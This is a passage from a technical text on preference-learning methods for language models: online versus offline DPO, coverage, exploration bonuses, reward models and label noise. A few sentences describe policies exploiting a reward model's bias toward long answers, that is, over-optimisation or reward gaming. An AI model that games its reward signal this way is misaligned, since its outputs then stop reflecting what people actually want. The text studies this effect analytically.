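An experiment on protein structures removes this difference. In *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026), Kalisz, Simons and colleagues fine-tuned Boltz-2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Boltz-2 is a diffusion model, which refines random noise into a structure, but a version of the DPO loss works for it too. The preference labels came from the TM-score, which compares a predicted structure with the known one. A perfect match scores 1, and a score above 0.5 generally means the overall fold is right.

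Each run could score a fixed number of structures. Offline DPO scored all of them at the start, paired structures scoring above the median with structures scoring below it, and trained on those pairs until it converged. Online DPO scored the same number over several rounds, generating new structures from the current model in each round.

On calmodulin, a protein of 144 amino acids, the offline model's average score stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 with 100, 500 or 1,000 structures. The online model did about as well as the offline one with 100 structures, but reached 0.708 with 1,000. Too little training doesn't explain the offline result, since the offline runs with 1,000 structures took about 22 hours each and the online runs about an hour and a half. Offline DPO also did worse than drawing the same number of structures from the original Boltz-2 and keeping the best tenth, which gave an average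 of about 0.60 without any training.

The comparison is still flawed because the online version also made the current model the new reference model after each round, so the penalty for drifting applied only to the latest round's movement. The online model could therefore move further from the original Boltz-2 than the offline one could. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* avoids this difference by comparing policies at equal KL divergence. The online and offline figures also concern only one protein. Two methods that leave Boltz-2's weights unchanged scored higher than online DPO at the same budget, at about 0.73 and 0.81.

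### How one batch improves the next

For the same number of preference labels, comparing the current policy's own responses can be more informative because it changes which comparisons the data contain. Suppose the starting model produces the best response to a prompt with probability 1 in 1,000, the alternatives are all equally good, and raters prefer the best response to any of them 90% of the time. Among 10,000 pairs sampled from the starting model, about 20 compare the best response with another one. The best response's true advantage is 2.2 on the Bradley–Terry reward scale, and 20 comparisons estimate this with a standard error of about 0.75.

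Suppose training on these pairs raises the probability of the best response to 10%. The next 10,000 pairs from the updated model would include about 1,800 useful comparisons, and the standard error would fall to 0.08. Another 10,000 pairs from the starting model would have added only about 20.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) call this the *coverage improvement principle* in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They prove a version of it for a simplified class of policies, in which each response has a fixed list of numerical features. The policy multiplies the reference model's probability for a response by the exponential of a weighted sum of those features, and training has to find the weights of the best policy.

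The measure of coverage compares how much the features vary among the sampling policy's responses with how much they vary among the best policy's. If the sampled responses barely differ in some feature, comparing them reveals little about that feature's weight. Let C be the worst value of this measure over all policies within a given distance of the best one. A large C means poor coverage. In the hardest cases, the error of any offline method that uses n pairs from the starting model shrinks only as √(C/n), so reaching an error of ε takes about C/ε² pairs.

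On-policy DPO works in rounds, sampling each batch of pairs from the current model. If each batch is large enough relative to C, the first update moves the weights closer to the best ones by at least a constant factor. Coverage is better at the new weights, so a second batch of the same size is more informative and moves the weights closer again. The total number of pairs then grows as C · ln(1/ε). Ignoring constants, C = 10,000 and ε = 0.01 give about 46,000 pairs, compared with 100 million offline.

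But the error can't keep falling this fast, because each label is a random draw, and n draws can't determine a weight much more precisely than 1/√n, whichever policy generated the responses. Better coverage removes the extra error from uninformative comparisons, but the labels are still random. The proof also assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right and that the policy class contains the best policy, so it doesn't cover the misspecified cases in which DPO fails even with unlimited data.

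Kim and colleagues also show that informative comparisons can come from sources other than the current policy. If the features are known, a developer can calculate before training which responses would reveal most about the weights. Mixing these responses into the data guarantees convergence in two rounds, however poor the starting model's coverage. Nobody knows these features for everything a language model might write, but the result suggests that well-chosen offline data can make up for much of what a fixed dataset lacks.

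### When the best response almost never appears

The first batch has to be large enough for the process to begin. In the example above, 100 pairs from the starting model have only an 18% chance of containing the best response. Online DPO uses *passive sampling*, which means it draws responses from the policy without favouring untried ones. If the policy almost never writes the best response, a judge will almost never see it.

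Consider a prompt with two possible responses and β = 0.1. The reference model gives the better response a probability of e^(−1/β) = e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. Its reward is higher by 2, so raters would prefer it 88% of the time. By the formula for the best policy, its odds should rise by a factor of e^20, so the policy would give it almost every time. In each round, online DPO draws two responses from the current policy, and almost always both are the common one. The margin between identical responses is zero under every policy, so the loss on that pair is the same for every policy. After 11,000 rounds, there is still a 37% chance that the better response has never appeared.

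Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove a general result of this kind. For every β below about 0.087, there is a two-response problem in which online DPO can, with a probability that doesn't shrink as β does, remain at least 1/8 below the best possible RLHF objective for

½ · e^(1/(8β)) rounds

The number of rounds grows exponentially with 1/β, from about 11,000 at β = 0.0125 to 134,000 at β = 0.01. At DPO's default of β = 0.1, the proposition doesn't apply, and the formula would give fewer than two rounds.

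The case above, with a probability of 1 in 22,000 at β = 0.1, fails for the same reason but needs a larger reward difference than the proof uses. In the proof, the better response's reward is only ½ higher, and its starting probability is e^(−1/(8β)), which equals 1 in 22,000 when β = 0.0125. If it started at e^(−1/β) instead, making it the usual answer would add about β · (1/β) = 1 to the KL penalty and only ½ to the reward. The best policy would leave it rare, and online DPO would lose almost nothing by missing it. A reward difference of 2 is large enough to outweigh that penalty.

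The proposition describes a worst case. Its policy class contains only the reference model and the best policy, and the proof assumes that DPO keeps the reference model when the data favour neither. The two responses also have nothing in common, whereas in a language model, training on other responses or prompts may raise the probability of a good response long before the model first produces it. The result shows that sampling from the current policy isn't guaranteed to find a good response, but it doesn't show how often sampling fails in practice.

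Passive sampling depends on the policy's own randomness, which online training can reduce. Lanchantin and colleagues tracked the entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy dropped sharply during mathematics training in all the online and semi-online runs. It stayed level in the offline run, but there they measured it on the starting model's responses, so they could have missed a similar drop. Adding a loss term that rewards entropy did not reliably keep it stable. Entropy fell less on chat tasks.

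### How an exploration bonus works

*Deliberate exploration* favours responses about which little is known. The method that Xie and colleagues propose, XPO, does this by adding one term to the loss of online DPO. In each round, the current policy writes one response and the reference model writes another. A judge picks the better one, and the pair joins all the pairs from earlier rounds. The next policy is the one that minimises

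α · (sum of log π(y | x) over the responses that the reference model wrote) + (sum of the DPO losses on all pairs)

The first term is the *exploration bonus*, and α sets its size. Minimising it lowers the probability of the reference model's responses. Since probabilities sum to one, other responses become more likely, including some that the reference model rarely generates. The DPO losses counteract this where the reference model's responses are labelled as better.

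In the two-response problem, suppose again that the only choices are the reference model and the best policy, with β = 0.1 and α = 0.01. The first pair compares the common response with itself, so the DPO loss is 0.69 for both policies. The log-probability of the common response is about 0 under the reference model and −10 under the best policy. The bonus therefore lowers the best policy's total by 0.1, which breaks the tie, and XPO selects the best policy. In the second round, the best policy generates the rare response, and the judge compares it with the common response from the reference model. If the rare response wins, the DPO loss on this pair is 0.13 under the best policy and 0.69 under the reference model, so the preference data now also favor the best policy.

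Suppose instead that the rare response is bad and loses. The DPO loss on that pair is 2.13 under the new policy and 0.69 under the reference model. The difference of 1.43 exceeds the bonus, which is only 0.2 after two rounds, so XPO returns to the reference model. The bonus grows by 0.1 per round, and after about 13 more rounds XPO samples the rare response again. Exploration therefore produces an occasional bad response, but passive sampling would take thousands of rounds to test the rare response once.

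Reinforcement-learning theorists call this approach *optimism in the face of uncertainty* because it treats untested options as good until the evidence shows otherwise. The bonus is optimistic because the reward in DPO's derivation is β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) plus β log Z(x), where Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses. If a familiar response has a known reward, lowering π(y | x) requires a larger Z(x). A policy that gives familiar responses little probability therefore implies that some other responses are better.

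Xie and colleagues prove that the number of rounds XPO needs depends on *coverability*, the smallest constant C_cov for which a single distribution μ satisfies π(y | x) / μ(y | x) ≤ C_cov for every policy π in the class. Global coverage is the same condition with μ fixed as the reference model. In the two-response problem, C_glo is about 22,000, but C_cov is at most 2 because μ can give each response a probability of one half. For a real language model, C_cov could be very large if the policies in the class differ in unrelated ways. The theorem also assumes that each round minimizes the new loss exactly, which Xie and colleagues expect to become harder as β gets smaller.

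### Tests of exploration bonuses

The first test of XPO differed from the theorem's setup in several ways. Xie and colleagues ran three rounds on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with β = 0.1, drew both responses from the current policy, and set the bonus to zero in the last round. XPO beat the same procedure without a bonus by about two points on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can shift win rates by three to four points, so a two-point difference could be chance.

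Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that the usual theoretical version of the bonus doesn't encourage exploration. That version favors reward models that raise the highest value of the RLHF objective any policy could reach. A reward model can do this by adding the same constant to all its rewards, which changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. Li and colleagues prove that, with the ordinary KL penalty, training yields the same policies with or without this bonus. The practical implementations, including XPO's, avoid this problem because they replace the theoretical bonus with approximations.

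Their condition is that the bonus must favour a response more the less often earlier policies have produced it. In practice, they substitute the reference model for the earlier policies. One bonus that meets this condition penalises the average probability of the reference model's responses. They apply it only to rejected responses, to avoid lowering the probability of good ones.

| Test | No bonus | XPO | Bonuses of Li and colleagues |
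|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (Xie and colleagues) | 27.3 | 29.4 | – |
| Arena-Hard (Xie and colleagues) | 24.9 | 27.2 | – |
| Win rate against the starting model, Mistral 7B | 78.4 | 79.7 | 79.7 to 81.0 |
| Win rate against the starting model, Llama 3 8B | 73.1 | 72.4 | 74.3 to 75.0 |
| Hard mathematics, 16 attempts per problem | 56.9 | – | 61.9 to 62.8 |

On general chat prompts, the new bonuses gained one to three points over plain iterative DPO, while XPO gained on one model but lost on the other. The responses became hardly more varied, with the share of distinct four-word sequences rising from 84.2% to at most 84.5%. But the policies did write more responses that were unlikely under the reference model. There may be little to discover on chat prompts, because a model that has had supervised fine-tuning often produces reasonable answers already.

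The mathematics test is closer to the problem the theory describes. Li and colleagues began with about 17,000 problems and removed the 5,000 that Qwen2.5 7B solved within two attempts. They trained the model on the rest and counted a test problem as solved if any of 16 attempts was correct. The largest gain was on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, where the score rose from 57.8% to between 64.6% and 65.8%. This fits the prediction that a bonus helps most when the starting model rarely writes a correct answer.

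Performance was stable when the bonus was between a millionth and a hundredth of the main loss. Larger bonuses interfered with learning from the labels, and smaller ones had no effect.

### Where fixed pairs are enough

Sampling fresh responses is less attractive when each one is expensive. A research agent, which answers questions by searching the web and reading pages, may make ten or more tool calls for a single answer. *OffSeeker* reports a trial in which 50 steps of GRPO cost about $350 in search fees and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. It estimates that the search fees for training two other agents online were more than $2,900 for one and $4,300 for the other.

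OffSeeker is an agent trained entirely offline, first on 33,000 worked examples and then with DPO on pairs from its own attempts. DPO improved its score on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. It then beat WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning, on three benchmarks and lost to it on the other three. On the Chinese version of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, WebExplorer scored 31.8 and OffSeeker 26.6. The two agents learned from different data, so their scores don't isolate the effect of online training. The developers report no search fees for OffSeeker, which must leave out the searches made while collecting its examples and pairs. Those fees are paid only once, however, and other developers can reuse the data.

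Comparing the same agent before and after an online stage is more direct, and the results vary widely. According to scores that *OffSeeker* collects from other projects, reinforcement learning raised the 30-billion-parameter WebSailor-V2 from 28.3 to 44.1 on the Chinese BrowseComp but lowered DeepDive-9B from 15.7 to 15.1. OffSeeker's own results show that offline training can produce a competitive agent, but not that an online stage would have added nothing.

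Many developers combine offline and online training. Six of the eight other research-agent systems that *OffSeeker* compares did so, though "offline" there includes supervised fine-tuning as well as preference learning. Tülu 3, which Lambert lists among models trained with DPO, also went through online reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

Training offline first makes sense because a policy learns nothing from online training on a problem it never solves. In the mathematics runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, a problem with only wrong attempts produced no preference pair for DPO, and under GRPO every attempt's reward equalled the group average, so no attempt gained or lost probability. An offline dataset can include a correct solution from another source. Once the policy has trained on it and produces some correct attempts of its own, passive sampling can take over. The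 source of the pairs still matters, as the mathematics experiment by Yan and colleagues showed.

### Exploration also finds errors in the reward signal

A policy that tries more responses will come across more bad ones that the reward model scores highly. Lanchantin and colleagues used Athene-RM-8B as the reward model in their chat experiment. It tends to favour long answers, so responses grew longer during online and semi-online training. To offset this, they chose which checkpoint to keep using a length-adjusted reward. An exploration bonus could make such errors more common, because it steers the policy towards unfamiliar responses, which a reward model may score less accurately.

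The effect on other abilities was much larger. Online DPO on chat prompts alone, using only the reward model's scores, raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 32.0% to 62.8% with GPT-4o as judge, but lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. A model that had reached 58.7% on Math500 through online math training fell to 33.3% after chat training.

Training on both tasks together largely prevented this. With mathematics problems and chat prompts in every batch, the model reached 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval. Because the mathematics problems were scored against correct answers, the policy couldn't raise its score on them by writing longer or more impressive responses. The experiment doesn't include Math500 scores for the offline chat run, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from sampling new responses. A model trained offline on the same reward model's labels would also have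 learned some of the reward model's preferences.

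## Why online training helps without new human labels

Many online experiments use outside information, such as the known protein structures that Kalisz and colleagues used or the answer checker of Lanchantin and colleagues, and a policy that receives more information ought to do better. But online training also beats offline training when its only feedback comes from a reward model trained on the same pairs that DPO uses, which is harder to explain.

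### The information puzzle

Suppose a developer has 10,000 labelled pairs. For an offline run, she trains the policy on them with DPO. For an online run, she trains a reward model on them, then uses the policy to generate 100,000 new responses for the reward model to score. Every score depends only on the 10,000 labels, the starting weights of the two models and some random numbers. The offline run could use all of these too, so the online run uses no extra human judgement.

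A theorem called the data processing inequality makes this precise. Let H stand for the raters' preferences, D for the dataset and R for the reward model trained on it. Then

I(H; R) ≤ I(H; D)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The inequality holds because R depends on H only through D. Training a reward model can lose information about what people prefer, but it can't add any, and neither can sampling from the policy.

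*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO return the same policy if the reward model and DPO's implicit reward can express exactly the same reward functions, training finds the exact optimum, and the policy class contains the resulting best policies. Under these conditions, the result holds however few pairs there are and however badly they cover the possible responses. Both methods fit the same reward function to the labels and differ only in how they represent it. The coverage theorem of Song and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because it assumes a limit on the reward model that doesn't apply to DPO's implicit reward.

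The inequality limits the information in a dataset, but a training method may use only part of that information. Swamy and colleagues compare this to a Sudoku, where the printed digits already determine the solution. Filling in another correct digit adds no information but makes the puzzle easier to solve. The comparison leaves open what online training makes easier.

### The same loss with different responses

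The debate started with *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, by Yunhao Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They used four public datasets: OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' answers.

Because people couldn't judge every new response, Tang and colleagues used a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters instead. They relabelled each dataset with it and treated its labels as the ground truth. In the offline runs, they trained a policy directly on the relabelled pairs. In the online runs, they used the same pairs to train a smaller preference model, which then labelled the policy's new responses. The policies and the smaller preference model each had 770 million parameters. Both kinds of run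 used the IPO loss, so they differed only in where the responses came from.

Tang and colleagues measured quality by having the golden model compare each policy's responses with a strong baseline's. In every setting, the win rate first rose as the policy moved away from the reference model, then fell. This is *over-optimisation*, where the policy keeps improving on the imperfect training signal after its true quality has started to drop. At the same KL divergence, the online policies generally won more often, and their best win rates were higher on all four datasets. Better tuning can't explain the online advantage, since they tried many settings offline and only one online.

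### Shuffling the online run

Perhaps online training works better because its responses are more varied. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved the 4,000 batches of 32 labelled pairs that one online run had trained on. Training a new copy of the starting model on these batches in their original order repeats the same updates and produces the same policy. The researchers then shuffled the pairs and trained another copy.

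The shuffled copy trained on the same responses and verdicts as the online run, but its first batches could include text from the end of that run, which the starting model would hardly ever write. Overall it did little better than ordinary offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where it came close to the online run. Light shuffling did no harm, and performance dropped sharply only when the shuffling went beyond a certain amount. This fits the semi-online results, in which responses from a slightly outdated policy worked almost as well as fresh ones.

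Order mattered much less with the Best-of-2 loss, −log π(y_w | x), which raises the probability of the better response and ignores the worse one. With this loss, the shuffled copy matched the online run. This may be because IPO also lowers the probability of rejected responses. If the policy would almost never generate a rejected response anyway, lowering its probability further hardly improves the output and may move probability to responses that no label covers. Tang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

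Order also seemed to matter less for larger policies. When Tang and colleagues increased the policy to 11 billion parameters, the shuffled copy caught up considerably on two of three datasets, while ordinary offline training caught up more slowly. They count the shuffling experiment as evidence against coverage, and it does rule out coverage as the full explanation for small policies trained with IPO. But the results for Best-of-2 and larger policies suggest that coverage still accounts for part of the gap.

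### Better responses and better classifiers

Tang and colleagues tested whether better responses in the data would improve offline training. They had a fully trained online policy write both responses in every pair, and the golden model labelled them. Offline training on these pairs produced a policy only slightly better than the starting model.

A theorem in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) helps explain this. It describes one step of DPO, ignoring how training on one response affects others. A response becomes more likely if it beats its competitors in the data more often than the policy's implicit rewards predict. At the start, those rewards predict a 50% chance for every pair. Two responses from the same excellent policy also beat each other about half the time, so DPO does little to raise their probabilities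 as a group. The labels record which of the two is better, but not that both are far better than what the starting model writes.

Kim, Bai and colleagues did find some benefit from better responses. They replaced the chosen responses in UltraFeedback with the best of several samples from the starting model, as judged by an outside reward model. DPO on the new pairs beat DPO on the original ones in 52.7% of comparisons, and in 58.6% after a second round with samples from the improved model. Unlike the DeepMind responses, the first round's replacements were responses the starting model could already produce, but the reward model's choices added new information.

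Tang and colleagues considered another remedy, making the policy a better classifier. DPO and IPO train the policy as a classifier, but offline policies reached only about 70% accuracy on their training pairs, while the separate preference models reached 70% to 90%. Among the offline policies, there was little correlation between classification accuracy and response quality. The online policies produced the best responses, yet their accuracy on the original pairs stayed just under 50%. No policy could rank its own samples significantly better than chance.

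These results concern the policy's own verdicts. They leave open whether online training benefits from having a more accurate *separate* judge.

### Judging can be easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues argue that online training helps even without new human labels. They trained Pythia models, which are small open language models, to summarise Reddit posts. The reward model started from the same SFT model as the policy and trained on the same preference pairs. For each prompt, the policy wrote 25 summaries, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new pair. The loss, settings and number of training steps were the same as for offline DPO. With GPT-4o as judge, the online policy's win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO.

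In the first of these comparisons, the starting model wrote all the summaries before training began. Strictly, this is offline training on a new dataset that is on-policy at first, so continual sampling can't have produced the gain.

Swamy and colleagues argue that online training helps because judging a response is often simpler than writing one, just as checking a completed Sudoku is easier than solving it. They call this difference a *generation–verification gap*. If people judge summaries by a fairly simple standard, a reward model can learn it from relatively few pairs. Reinforcement learning then needs to consider only policies that are best by some simple standard, whereas DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the labels but follow no such standard. Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO would return the same policy as RLHF if it were limited to the same policies, assuming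 that the model classes can express the solutions. They know of no practical way to impose that limit without first training a reward model.

It may seem odd that one task is simpler, since a reward function determines its best policy and vice versa. The difference arises because a policy writes one token at a time. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, spell this out. The formula for the best policy also works for single tokens if a quantity q replaces the reward. For the last token, q is the reward of the whole response. For earlier tokens,

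q(token) = β log( average of exp( q(next token)/β ) )

where the average is over next tokens drawn from the reference model.

Suppose responses have two tokens and β = 1. The reward is 2 if the second token is right and 0 if it is wrong, whatever the first token is. The reference model gets the second token right half the time after "Air" and one time in ten after "Sea". The value q of each first token, which is the log of the average exponentiated reward under the reference model, is log(0.5e² + 0.5) = 1.43 for "Air" and log(0.1e² + 0.9) = 0.49 for "Sea". The best policy must therefore raise the reference model's odds of "Air" over "Sea" by a factor of about 2.6. A reward model only has to recognise the right second token, but the policy also has to learn how often the reference model produces it after each first token.

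The argument also assumes that neural networks can learn simple functions from fewer examples even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. It needs this assumption because reward models are often as large as policies and could represent equally complicated functions. Swamy and colleagues cite several theories of why the assumption might hold, but don't prove it for reward models.

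Some of their evidence supports the idea. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better. They also compared a separate reward model with one built from the policy's token probabilities and with DPO's implicit reward. The separate model predicted held-out preferences best, and DPO's implicit reward did worst. The three ranked in the same order when used to choose among many new summaries.

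In another experiment, which is harder to interpret, Swamy and colleagues built a dataset entirely from the starting model's summaries, labelled by GPT-4o. Online training from the starting model now did no better than offline DPO, although a further round of online training from the DPO policy still helped. They take this as evidence that reward models don't help merely by making better use of varied data. But it also suggests that some of the original 10 to 12 points came from training on the model's own summaries, as the DeepMind results would lead us to expect.

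### Where the advantage should disappear

If the generation–verification gap is responsible, online training shouldn't help on tasks that lack one. Swamy and colleagues tried two.

The first task was to write two-word summaries. Summaries this short need little planning, so writing one is hardly more complicated than judging one. Online training improved the win rate by about one point at most.

For the second, they replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a formula that measures how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. To apply this standard, a reward model would need the reference summary for each post, and a policy that had it could copy it. Online training did not improve the score, although there was still room for improvement, since a second pass of offline DPO raised it slightly.

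Both results match the prediction, but other explanations fit them too. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers the two-word ones better. And a reward model can't infer the wording of a reference summary it has never seen, so it would be poor at predicting which new responses score higher on ROUGE-L. Any theory in which online training depends on an accurate reward model would then predict failure.

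With unlimited data, online training should also lose its advantage, since DPO would eventually learn the best policy directly from the comparisons. Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the dataset, and the gap hardly changed. They conclude that summarisation needs far more pairs than they had, so this prediction remains untested. The prediction also requires the policy class to contain the best policy, which it doesn't in Gopalan and colleagues' example.

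### What a separate preference model contributes

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) measured the judge's contribution more directly in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They trained Pythia models of 2.8 billion parameters on about 4,700 prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data, using a larger reward model to supply the true preferences. The separate preference model had the same size, starting point and training pairs as the policy. It predicted the true preference probabilities more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did, and it was better at picking the best and worst of up to 16 new responses.

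They then asked whether offline training could use these better predictions. Their method, DP3O, trains a separate preference model on the fixed pairs and has it estimate the probability p that the chosen response in each pair is really the better one. The policy then trains on the same pairs with a soft label

t = α + (1 − α)p

and the loss −t log σ(m) − (1 − t) log σ(−m), where m is the margin. With α = 1 this is ordinary DPO, which always wants a larger margin. If p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, then t = 0.8, and the loss is lowest at a margin of 1.39. A larger margin makes the loss rise again. The policy writes no new responses at any stage.

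Zhang and colleagues compared DP3O with iterative DPO, a form of online training, run here for three rounds. In each round the policy wrote eight responses per prompt, and a judge chose the best and worst. The judge was the separate preference model in one version and the policy's own implicit reward in the other. The table gives the average of two win rates, one against the SFT model and one against the chosen responses in the dataset.

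| | Original responses | New responses |
|---|---|---|
| Without a separate preference model | 63.3% (DPO) | 66.8% |
| With a separate preference model, ordinary labels | – | 72.7% (iterative DPO) |
| With a separate preference model, soft labels | 68.0% (DP3O) | 74.3% |

In this experiment, new responses alone raised the win rate by 3.5 points, and a separate judge alone raised it by 4.7. Using both raised it by 9.4 points with ordinary labels and 11 with soft labels.

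DP3O closed only half of the gap between DPO and iterative DPO, although the paper describes DP3O and iterative DPO as comparable. It took 1.55 hours, 42% less than iterative DPO's 2.67, while ordinary DPO took 0.92. Soft labels alone weren't enough to produce the gain. Giving every pair the same soft label of 0.7 lowered the win rate to 54.7%, so the labels have to distinguish clear preferences from doubtful ones.

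The improvement over DPO was smaller on larger models. DP3O raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate from 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral 7B and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama 3 8B.

A separate reward model learns more than DPO from the same pairs, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because DPO's implicit reward is too flexible. It depends on a probability for every token in the response, while a reward model reduces the whole response to one score. They tested this by replacing the training labels with random ones. After three passes, DPO had memorised the random labels almost perfectly, while the separate model's loss stayed at the level of guessing. On real preferences, DPO's loss got worse. The test may reflect how quickly each model memorises under those settings rather than how much it could eventually memorise, but speed also matters when training lasts only a pass or two.

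Label noise may explain why online training helps without new human labels. Each label is partly random, and a model that memorises this noise learns less about the underlying preferences. A separate model that can't memorise it as easily has to rely on patterns shared by many pairs. Its preference predictions contain no more information than the dataset, but they may give the policy a less noisy version of it.

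The benefit depends on the judge staying reasonably accurate. Zhang and colleagues flipped 45% of the labels at random and retrained everything. With an inaccurate judge labelling its new responses, iterative DPO's win rate dropped to 11.3%, while DPO reached 37.6% and DP3O 39.9%.

### When the reward model or the policy is too limited

A separate reward model can also lead to worse results. Shi and colleagues work out when this happens by dropping the assumption that both the reward model and the policy can represent the right answer. They assume unlimited data and perfect training, so any remaining error comes from limits on what the models can represent.

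| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy class express the best policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both find the best policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO may not |
| No | Yes | DPO finds the best policy; RLHF may not |
| No | No | They tie if both can express the same rewards; otherwise either may win |

Gopalan and colleagues' one-parameter policy is an example of the second row. As an example of the third, suppose three responses are short, medium and long, with true rewards of 0, 2 and 1. The reward model can only add a fixed amount for each step in length. If raters compare every pair equally often, the best fit adds about 0.43 per step, because raters prefer the longer response more often overall. With β = 1 and a reference model that writes each response equally often, RLHF gives the long response a probability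 of 48% and the medium one 31%. DPO with an unrestricted policy gives the medium response 67%.

Shi and colleagues tested these cases on GPT-2 Large, an old model with 774 million parameters. They limited the policy by freezing half of its layers and limited the reward model by training only its last part. RLHF did better when the policy was limited and the reward was exact, and DPO did better when only the reward model was limited. The exact reward was the one that defined the right answer, so the result confirms the logic of the table but doesn't show which row a typical developer is in. Shi and colleagues argue that the second row is more common than the third for models of equal size, because the policy has to learn all the intermediate values of q as well as the reward.

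They also prove that online DPO can't always fix a limited policy class, even when it uses the true human preferences for every new pair. When neither the reward model nor the policy can express the right answer but both can express the same rewards, online DPO can beat both RLHF and offline DPO. This doesn't explain why online training helps without new human labels, because online DPO gets new human information in this case.

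With limited data, RLHF can outperform DPO even if both models can express the right answer. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which only k of d features affect the reward of the first token. After n pairs, a reward model trained with a method suited to this pattern has an error of at most about √(k log d / n). DPO's error is at least about d/n, because the intermediate values of q combine the reward with the reference model's behavior and so depend on many more features. Ignoring constants, if d = 10,000, k = 10 and n = 10,000, the reward model's error is at most 0.1 and DPO's is at least 1. However, the first bound shrinks more slowly as n grows, and beyond about a million pairs the two bounds no longer show that DPO is worse. This agrees with Swamy and colleagues' view that RLHF's advantage occurs with small datasets.

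### What would repair offline training

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Swamy and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and the two-token task all give reasons why a separate model can learn more than DPO from the same pairs. The DeepMind experiments concern which responses the policy trains on and in what order. The results for iterative DPO suggest that a good judge and suitable responses can both matter.

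The disagreement is about whether fresh samples have any value of their own. Tang and colleagues conclude that on-policy sampling is fundamentally necessary. Swamy and colleagues doubt this, since anyone with the reward model could in principle calculate the best policy without sampling. The judge can't be all that matters, because shuffling the online data did harm even though every verdict stayed the same. Fresh samples can't explain everything either, since DP3O improved on DPO. Swamy and colleagues may be right about what is possible in principle, but the shuffling experiment shows that IPO on a small policy falls well short of it.

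The explanations imply different fixes. If the policy needs responses close to its own, a developer should replace the old pairs with samples from the starting model and refresh them occasionally, because relabelling the old pairs would do little. If the policy needs a better judge, relabelling should help even when the responses stay the same, and DP3O is evidence that it does. But DP3O gives the policy the judge's verdicts only for responses in the dataset, so the policy can still go wrong on other responses, which may be why half of the gap remained.

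If the problem is that DPO learns slowly, more human labels should help. Swamy and colleagues expect the gap to be wider on long tasks that require planning. If the policy class is too limited to express the best policy, neither more labels nor fresher responses will reliably help. The developer would need a more capable policy, or a good reward model and reinforcement learning to find the best policy available.

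## Why the loss trusts wrong labels

More labels help only if most of them are right. Suppose the tired rater in the sky example meant to pick A but clicked on B. The dataset then lists B, the wrong explanation, as the chosen response. DPO trains on this pair exactly as it would on a correct one, because its loss, −log σ(m), has no term for the chance that the label is wrong. The harm depends partly on how common such labels are, which is hard to measure because a surprising label can have several causes.

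### Four causes of a surprising label

The rater's misclick produces a *mislabelled pair*, whose label is the reverse of the judgement it was meant to record. Real disagreement is different, because two careful raters may want different things, such as a one-line answer and a full explanation. In a *near-tie*, the two responses are about equally good, so the label could easily have gone the other way. A judgement may also be unstable, so that the same person would answer differently next week or under a slightly different wording.

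A single label looks the same in all four cases. Asking again helps to tell them apart:

| Cause | Same rater, asked again | Other raters |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Usually corrects it | Mostly choose the other response |
| Real disagreement | Repeats the answer | Split, but each repeats their own answer |
| Near-tie | Could go either way | Split about evenly |
| Unstable judgement | May change the answer | May be stable or equally unstable |

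In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue that only some disagreement is noise. If two people count how often a name appears in a document and get different totals, at least one has made a mistake. If they disagree about whether a sentence is sexist, both may be reporting their views accurately, and Kraus and Kroll would keep both answers. They also warn against forcing agreement with ever more detailed instructions. Researchers who did this for violence on television achieved high agreement but put a show of funny home videos in the same category as an action crime series.

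Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters split almost evenly when two rewards are close, and contrary labels become rarer as the difference grows. They make up about 5% of labels at a difference of 3, but only about 1 in 22,000 at a difference of 10. Accidental slips don't follow this pattern, because a rater can misclick on an obvious pair as easily as on a close one. If 2% of labels are slips, about 2% of labels on even the clearest pairs will be wrong.

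### How often labels conflict

In *TaP* (2025), Jin, Shen and colleagues compared how three PhD students and six language models judged 300 pairs of Chinese responses. Any two students agreed on 77% to 80% of the pairs, any two models on 90% to 96%, and a student and a model on 74% to 90%. The models' consistency doesn't show that their labels are more accurate, since models trained on similar text may share mistakes. The human disagreement isn't all a matter of taste either, since the students all had research interests in computer science but judged responses on subjects from across the university curriculum.

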